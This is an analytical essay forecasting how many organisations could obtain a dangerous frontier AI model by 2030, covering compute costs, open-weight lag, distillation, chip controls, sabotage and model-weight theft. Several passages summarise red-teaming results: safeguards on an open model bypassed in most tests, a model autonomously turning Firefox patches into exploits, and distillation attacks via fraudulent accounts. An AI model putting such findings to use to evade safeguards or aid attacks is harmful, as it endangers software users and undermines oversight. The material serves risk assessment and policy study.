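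Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50 over roughly two years, or about sevenfold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Some developers used up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance.

That difference in skill is a serious obstacle for a newcomer. If the best developers' requirements fall tenfold a year, an organisation that is 61 times less efficient is almost two years behind them. If they fall threefold a year, it is nearly four years behind. But the figure probably exaggerates the value of secret methods. It describes Microsoft, whose small Phi models learned partly from text an OpenAI model had written, according to Kembery. A newcomer could copy that technique without knowing Microsoft's secrets.

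Secrets also leak, or others rediscover them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Even so, the essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't match them, since the leaders can copy too and usually pay more for talent. That conclusion is about keeping up with the frontier, whereas an organisation aiming at a fixed threshold can still meet its goal if it gets there two years after the leaders.

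### Do efficiency gains reach small developers?

The cost formula assumes that a better algorithm helps everyone in the same proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges this with experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times more efficient in small training runs and 26 times more efficient in runs 30 times larger. If that trend continued to runs of 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would be more than 20,000 times.

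Measured efficiency gains could overstate how far training costs will fall for latecomers. The advantage of transformers over the older design widens as training runs grow, so an analyst who compares new models with old ones will record continuing progress even after every developer has switched. A latecomer in 2030 would already be using transformers and would get no discount from that part of the trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that depend on scale. The remaining factor is about 2.6 over 11 years, or 9 percent a year. At that rate, and with constant chip prices, a model that took $1 billion worth of compute to train would still take over $770 million worth three years later.

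None of the experiments exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP, however, so the result for 10²³ extrapolates the trend by a factor of 100,000. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of recent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also cautions that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and that a laboratory with little compute might look for different ones.

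Direct comparisons of recent models count against the 9 percent figure too. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute. Some of the gain may have come from training on stronger models' outputs, or from letting the newer model reason longer before answering, but the result is still hard to reconcile with almost no progress at fixed scale. Scale probably explains part of the historical trend, which is a good reason to choose *g* below 10 for organisations training without outside help.

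### Will small developers converge on the leaders?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further than Pilz and colleagues and argue that the leaders' advantage will itself shrink. "Meek" models are ones that developers train on a small, fixed budget. The argument starts from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute *C* rises, but with diminishing returns:

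loss = *A* × *C*^(−0.155) + *L*₀

*A* is a constant and *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Better chips and algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by 3.9 each year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The gap in loss between the two models widens at first, then shrinks towards zero as both approach *L*₀.

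The timing weakens the argument as a guide to 2030. With these numbers, the gap peaks a little over three years after the two developers start with equal budgets, and after ten years it is still more than 40% of its peak. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, the gap peaks at about ten years. Lynch told MIT Sloan that the largest models would not "stay significantly more powerful for long", but under the equation a significant lead could last well over a decade. The data is also inconclusive. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, the gap appeared steady or growing.

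The most useful criticism comes partly from the same researchers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that models' scores must converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Scores on measures without a maximum usually don't converge. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power doesn't improve a program's chances against people, but it still helps against another program.

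The same distinction separates the two versions of the example question. There is a limit to how well an AI can do a task like helping someone carry out a particular attack on unchanging defences, and Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to manage such tasks eventually. Beating a rival's AI is a contest in which the side with a small advantage can keep winning. The fixed-level version of the question is closer to the case of unchanging defences, but it doesn't match it fully because defenders will be using better AI too.

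### Illustrative values for 2030

No published forecast estimates how many organisations could train a model above the fixed threshold, so the values here are illustrative. They use the square-root distribution and assume that a frontier model cost $300 million to train at the end of 2025. Costs then grow by a factor of 3.5 each year until someone passes the threshold. After that, the compute needed to match the first model falls by a factor of 3, 6 or 10 each year, and chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate.

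The low and central cases include $30 million for staff, data and experiments. The high case includes $10 million for these, on the assumption that AI does more of the research. In the central case, about 23 organisations have enough money, but more than half of them lack the researchers or the data, or can't get the chips because of export controls.

The date of the first capable model affects the estimate more than any other input. Moving it a year earlier in the central case raises the number of actors with enough money from 23 to about 53, and moving it a year later cuts the number to four or five. If no one trains a capable model by the end of 2030, the number is zero.

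| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model above the threshold | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| Cost of that model | $45 billion | $13 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Annual fall in compute needed | 3 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| Cost of matching it by the end of 2030 | $10 billion | $190 million | $11 million |
| **Organisations able to train one** | **3** | **10** | **100** |

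## Estimating how fast capability spreads through open weights and distillation

If just one developer published the weights of a capable model, governments and private groups everywhere could download it within hours. Their probability of acquiring a model, *a* in the sum over candidates, would rise to nearly one. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and whether any developer would still publish a model that had passed the threshold.

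### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. To measure it, an analyst gives both kinds of model the same tests, finds the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and counts the days between them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index of ability. Epoch AI has a general index and another for cybersecurity, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the cyber results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own cyber comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

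| Source and date | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |

Raschka's two figures both describe Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open-weight model had been released by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114 days.

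The fixed-level version of the example question depends on the lag on release day, which gives the date when an open-weight model first passes the threshold. The near-leader version depends on the lag on 31 December 2030. If that lag were three months, everyone able to run the best open-weight model independently would be within six months of the leader. If it were seven months, none of them would be, and the count would fall back to a handful.

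The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. A closed model counted as clearly better if the open one scored higher in fewer than 5 percent of repeated estimates. The lag averaged four months under this rule and six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

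Lags are often longer on specialised or lengthy tasks than on general tests. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, just below two closed models from April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (165). Some of the scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai had published the weights around the end of August, so the lag at release was closer to four months than to the six or seven between April and October.

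AISI found a similar difference between short and long tasks. On 70 tests of specific hacking skills, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. But blacking out a country for a month would be a long operation, so the lag of almost seven months is probably the better guide to the fixed threshold.

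Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures for the cyber lag have fallen since 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides language models into three eras and finds that open models matched the closed model that began each era in half the time it took in the era before. Three eras give only two halvings, though, and other data show no steady decline. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025, slightly shorter than the lag in early 2026. The releases in Raschka's comparison lagged by 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, followed by 175 days for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December.

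### Tuning to tests and models kept private

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones may be too low, because developers can train a model to do well on public tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps for this reason. When its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

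Cyber capability may be an exception. The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* compares Z.ai's GLM 5.1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ten private hacking scenarios, based on flaws the testers had found themselves, and GLM 5.1 did better. Ten scenarios from one company can't settle whether cyber capability is an exception, but tuning a model to public tests would not have helped it on these private ones.

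Private models are a bigger problem for this forecast. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. If a laboratory keeps a model to itself for three months before release, a measured lag of four months is really seven. During those three months, the laboratory or its government may already be a capable actor.

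### Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each

Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. An attacker who works out the flaw from a fix can use it against people still running the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone. They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model also had a few simple tools and no help after its first instruction. It had to build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

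GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which was not public, so the six successes are not independent. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, and later attacks should be harder. The $1,000 also excludes most of what the team spent on Firefox, which was more than $100,000 including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for the model to work in. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no working attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in a separate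 test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Stealing files from people who visit a web page is far less destructive than killing a million people or cutting off a country's electricity. The experiment is better evidence about who can afford to develop exploits that steal files this way. In April, building them required great skill or access to a restricted model. Six months later, any government could pay for thousands of attempts.

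### Has open release been dangerous so far?

Before the Firefox results came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and he saw little public sign of harm more than a month after its release. A burst of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it. He doubts that "fine" is the right word for the costly changes he expects software companies to make. He also notes that an attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit a page that contains it.

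The case for openness is largely about defence. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its data private and rely on the model not changing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but one critic calls this claim overstated.

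Attackers get the same model, usually without working safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's protections in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested earlier open models.

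We can infer little about the count from a quiet few months after a release, because the count includes governments that could attack but have chosen not to, but we can infer something about defences. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The fixed threshold depends on the defences in place at the time, so an open-weight model that matches the first capable model eight months later may no longer pass it.

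### What distillation copies

Distillation is one reason the lag is so short. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, such as programming problems, and records its answers, with the intermediate reasoning if possible. The developer discards the poor answers and trains its own model to produce the rest. It then tests the new model and collects more examples wherever the results are weak. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that this method is common and legitimate, and that laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors use it on Claude, GPT and other closed models in breach of the companies' terms.

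Distillation can pass on any skill that shows in a model's answers, such as writing code, using software tools or reasoning through a problem. It doesn't copy the weights, and it works best if the developer already has a good base model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total is 32 billion tokens, whereas developers pre-train leading models on trillions. So distillation on this scale could shape the later stages of training but couldn't replace pre-training.

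Later training stages alone can produce a much more dangerous model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. A model can also surpass the stronger model it learned from. GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, from which it allegedly learned, in the ten private hacking scenarios.

Accusations of distillation grew over the year. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot,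 as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026) that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. The accusers do have commercial and strategic interests, but their figures are detailed enough to make large-scale copying likely. The figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes.

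A rough calculation suggests how much the lag would grow without it. Suppose a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower catches up with that model after *t* years:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

Reasonable values of *g* are about 6 for a developer without a stronger model to copy and 15 for a developer with one. Reducing *g* from 15 to 6 multiplies *t* by about 1.5, whatever the value of *k*, so a six-month lag would become nine months. In practice, American companies could not cut off distillation completely. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is hard to prevent. Keeping the strongest models private would work better, because a rival can't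 collect answers from a model that neither it nor its suppliers can use.

### Will developers keep publishing?

Releasing weights for free wins users and puts pressure on competitors. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap open models will destroy the leading laboratories' profits. Amazon has another motive, since it rents out computing power and can earn money when customers run Ergo.

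Giving a model away becomes more expensive as training costs rise. If the first model above the threshold costs $13 billion and chip prices stay the same, matching it eight months later would cost about $4 billion, or roughly half that with distillation. Few companies could give away such a model without another way to earn the money back, and a state that paid for one might want to keep it to itself.

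Some developers are already more cautious about releasing dangerous capabilities. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory they knew of to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay was very short, but it sets a precedent for holding back a more dangerous model for longer.

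Beijing may make that choice for its companies. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. It doesn't restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

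The draft is lenient towards open release, but officials could still refuse even a simplified licence. They would have good reason to refuse if a model could black out a large country, because foreign governments and armed groups could use it against China. But open models also spread Chinese technology abroad and weaken American companies, and officials might not recognise a dangerous model before its release.

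A Chinese ban on open-weight releases would slow open release but might not end it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing, the lag would have roughly doubled to six months. That is short compared with the two years between the first capable model and the forecast date in the central case. However, Amazon might also hesitate to publish a model that dangerous.

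### Illustrative values for the lag and open release

The central estimate of the lag is eight months. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on cyber tests at release, and the estimate adds another four to account for models kept private and slower progress on long operations. The high case keeps the lag at four months. The low case assumes a year, because leading laboratories keep their best models private and limit distillation.

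The central estimate of the chance of release assumes that four Chinese developers match the first capable model by the end of 2030, and that there is a 50 percent chance Beijing stops all of them from publishing. If it doesn't, each has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing, so the chance that at least one does is 59 percent. Beijing's possible veto reduces this to about 30 percent. Including a separate 10 percent chance of a release from another country raises it to 37 percent, which is rounded to 35 in the table.

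The other two chances are rougher judgments. In the low case, open developers catch up only as 2030 ends, so one of them would have to be unusually quick to release a model in time. In the high case, they have more than two and a half years to publish, and the cost of matching the first capable model keeps falling. All three chances depend on the date assumed for that first model, and better defences would lower them.

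| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model above the threshold | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| **Open-weight lag** | **12 months** | **8 months** | **4 months** |
| Open developers match that model | End of 2030 | August 2029 | April 2028 |
| **Chance of an open release by the end of 2030** | **5%** | **35%** | **80%** |

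## Estimating what chip controls and sabotage prevent

Every developer needs chips to train a model, even if it relies on distillation. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, explains that governments can control chips more easily than algorithms or know-how because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. As Barnett notes, a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers make the advanced memory and lithography machines those factories need. New chipmaking processes have usually taken decades to mature, so a rival supply chain is unlikely to appear suddenly.

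Chip controls can reduce the number of actors with militarily decisive AI in three ways. They can stop an actor from ever getting enough chips to train it, delay an actor that has to wait for chips or use worse ones, and make training easier to detect. A government that knows where the chips are has a better chance of noticing a large training run and stopping it.

### American rules in December 2026

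The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. In January 2026 it relaxed them slightly, agreeing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but by November Nvidia had stopped shipping. About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. Beijing could approve those imports much faster than anyone could build a chip factory.

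Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

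The rule defines "significant" as a total processing performance above 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule covers much smaller projects too.

The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. It exempts many American-owned buyers. It also rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. A French or Japanese company with enough money can still buy or rent American chips, so the controls mostly affect how many Chinese organisations can train a capable model.

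### Reported delays in China

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could push the launch into 2027.

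Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases could mean a short delay or a long one. If each release were as close to the frontier as before, the company's latest model would be only three months older on average. If Moonshot instead progressed at half speed, it would fall another six months behind every year, for a total of two years by the end of 2030.

On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

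### How much smuggling gets through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. One calculation adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Another multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the amount each sells. Combining the two gives a central estimate equal to the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power at the time, and slightly more than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would provide.

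Two alleged schemes, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the documented diversion cases. The researchers had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known, and they used a range of 10 to 80 percent. Their result is close to earlier estimates, but this is weak confirmation because they took part of their method from one of those estimates.

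Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Even the bottom of the range would supply two or three clusters of 100,000 chips. Smuggling has therefore probably given China's leading developers enough chips for frontier training despite the controls. It is much less clear that a smaller or more isolated country could smuggle chips on that scale.

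### Can China make its own?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

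Chinese developers can still train on domestic chips, though at a higher cost. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of its V4 model's training. The model was released in April 2026. It is unclear whether the chips were used for pre-training, the most expensive stage. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed training of an earlier DeepSeek model.

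An actor whose chip supply equals a small share of Nvidia's output will find it hard to stay within six months of the leader, but may still pass a fixed capability threshold later. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. It has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but is large enough for many of today's frontier training runs.

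### When a delay works like a ban

The formula for a follower's lag also gives the delay that a control causes. A developer left with 1/*k* of the chips it would otherwise have is delayed by ln *k* / ln *g* years, where *g* is again the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

| Share of chips lost | Delay if *g* = 3 | Delay if *g* = 6 | Delay if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
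| Half | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Three quarters | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Nine tenths | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

By this measure, stopping all smuggling into China would have set its developers back only about three months at the central rate. The real delay would probably have been longer, because developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

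A delay changes the 2030 count only if it is longer than the time a developer has to spare. In the central case for open-weight models, the first capable model appears at the end of 2028 and open developers match it in August 2029. A five-month delay would move the match to January 2030, and open developers would still be counted. A 17-month delay would move it to January 2031 and remove them from the count, as a ban would.

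A developer with fewer chips has less room for delay. Suppose a Chinese company has only the Horinger site, at its projected 2028 size, and that an hour on an H100 cost $2 at the end of 2025. In the central case, training the first capable model there would take about 17 years with the methods of late 2028. With the methods of late 2030, it would take under six months, and the company would finish in June 2031. Starting earlier with less efficient methods wouldn't let it finish sooner. With two and a half times as many chips, it could finish in December 2030. The shortage would delay the company by only about six months, but that would be enough to exclude it from a count on 31 December 2030. In a forecast for 2035, the same shortage would make almost no difference.

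### How limits on compute could fail

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a stricter system than today's export controls. Under it, governments would ban training above a compute limit, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and check that other countries were doing the same. Barnett identifies 15 developments, in four groups, that could make this much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each one is.

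| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | People defeating the monitoring |
| Compute limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning | Distributed training; failed restrictions on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate autonomously | None | None |
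| Politics | None | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

All five of the "almost impossible" entries concern knowledge or software. A government can confiscate a chip, but it can't make researchers forget a method or prove that someone has deleted every copy of a model. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and the line between "difficult" and "almost impossible" is blurry. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also says that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible.

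Distributed training, which splits the training of one model across many separate clusters, mainly makes training harder to detect. It doesn't reduce the total compute needed, so it doesn't help a developer who can't get the chips. A run that needs 100,000 H100s would have to be split across more than 130 clusters to keep each one below the November rule's limit. The rule treats linked data centres as one, but officials have to discover the links before they can enforce that. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise them. Governments could also monitor smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more sites.

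Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even if nobody cheats. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 2,800 in two years and 460 in three, which is below the November limit. A government would have to keep lowering its limit and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett warns that controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

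### Threatening to sabotage rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the major powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state's project threatened to give it control over the others, a rival could secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, the rival could attack the data centre's cooling or power, or bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already the default, because data centres are hard to defend. Putting one deep underground would take several extra years and could raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

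Deterrence is meant for the major powers. To keep capability away from terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer and the chips, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. The chips could also verify their own location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these features would reduce smuggling but not eliminate it.

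Controlling chips is comparable to controlling uranium only until someone has trained a model. Each new bomb needs more uranium, but copying a model takes no further training. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on only a few. A large military operation would need many more chips, but chip controls are still much more useful before a dangerous model exists than afterwards.

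Sabotage that delayed the first capable model could greatly lower the count, since a one-year delay cuts the central estimate of the number of organisations with enough money from about 23 to four or five. But sabotage could also raise the near-leader count, because an attack that set the leader back six months would give rivals that long to catch up.

The threat also has to be believable. Barnett notes that leaders might be unwilling to attack another country's data centres, but thinks those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably follow through. That is plausible if the target is a project close to dominance, but much less so if it is a country matching a two-year-old model, since few governments would risk war with a major power to prevent that. The fixed-level version of the question still counts such a country.

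Secret sabotage is also a weak deterrent because its target may not realise it was attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs, partly because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. But a government that blames a software fault has no reason to give up and can run the training again. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which they give as an example, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it.

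### Illustrative values for exclusion and delay

The central estimate of ten organisations able to train a capable model already leaves out those that can't get chips under export controls. To avoid double counting, the shares below cover only further exclusions from the November rule, later restrictions and sabotage. In the central case, two of the ten are excluded, one a Chinese developer that relied on renting chips abroad and the other a project elsewhere that fails to get a licence or suffers sabotage. In the low case, one of three is excluded, assuming Washington brings back worldwide licensing. The high case assumes that controls are loose and smugglers adapt to them.

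The delay applies to the remaining developers in countries under chip controls, most of them Chinese, and not to American or allied developers. The assumed loss of chips is three quarters in the low case (*g* = 3), half in the central case (*g* = 6) and a third in the high case (*g* = 10).

The last row adds the delay to the dates when open-weight developers would otherwise match the first capable model, assuming the leading open-weight developers are still Chinese. The delay pushes those dates past the forecast date only in the low case.

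| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Further share of would-be trainers excluded** | **33%** | **20%** | **5%** |
| **Delay to the rest, if under chip controls** | **15 months** | **5 months** | **2 months** |
| Chinese open-weight developers match the first capable model | March 2032 | January 2030 | June 2028 |

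## Estimating how many states will steal a frontier model

Chip controls can stop a state from training a model, but they do little to stop it from stealing one. In the central case, the first model above the threshold costs $13 billion to train, but its weights take up only a few terabytes and would fit on a single hard drive. A state that could never train such a model could therefore have a copy overnight. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that, besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, or internal layout, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The computing power needs its own estimate.

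States can also steal models that no outsider can download or distil. In August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model that it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Five grades of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five grades by the resources behind them.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
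|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

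The five security levels match the grades of attacker, so a laboratory at level 3 can probably stop attackers up to grade 3. The budgets understate what states can do, because a grade 5 attacker also has infrastructure and access built up over decades, and expertise years ahead of public research. The most capable states run only a handful of operations at that grade, but each of these states can run more than a hundred grade 4 operations a year.

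RAND lists 38 types of attack, including exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, compromising suppliers, entering buildings, and bribing or coercing staff. Good protection against one type doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so even a company that guards its main servers perfectly could have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy.

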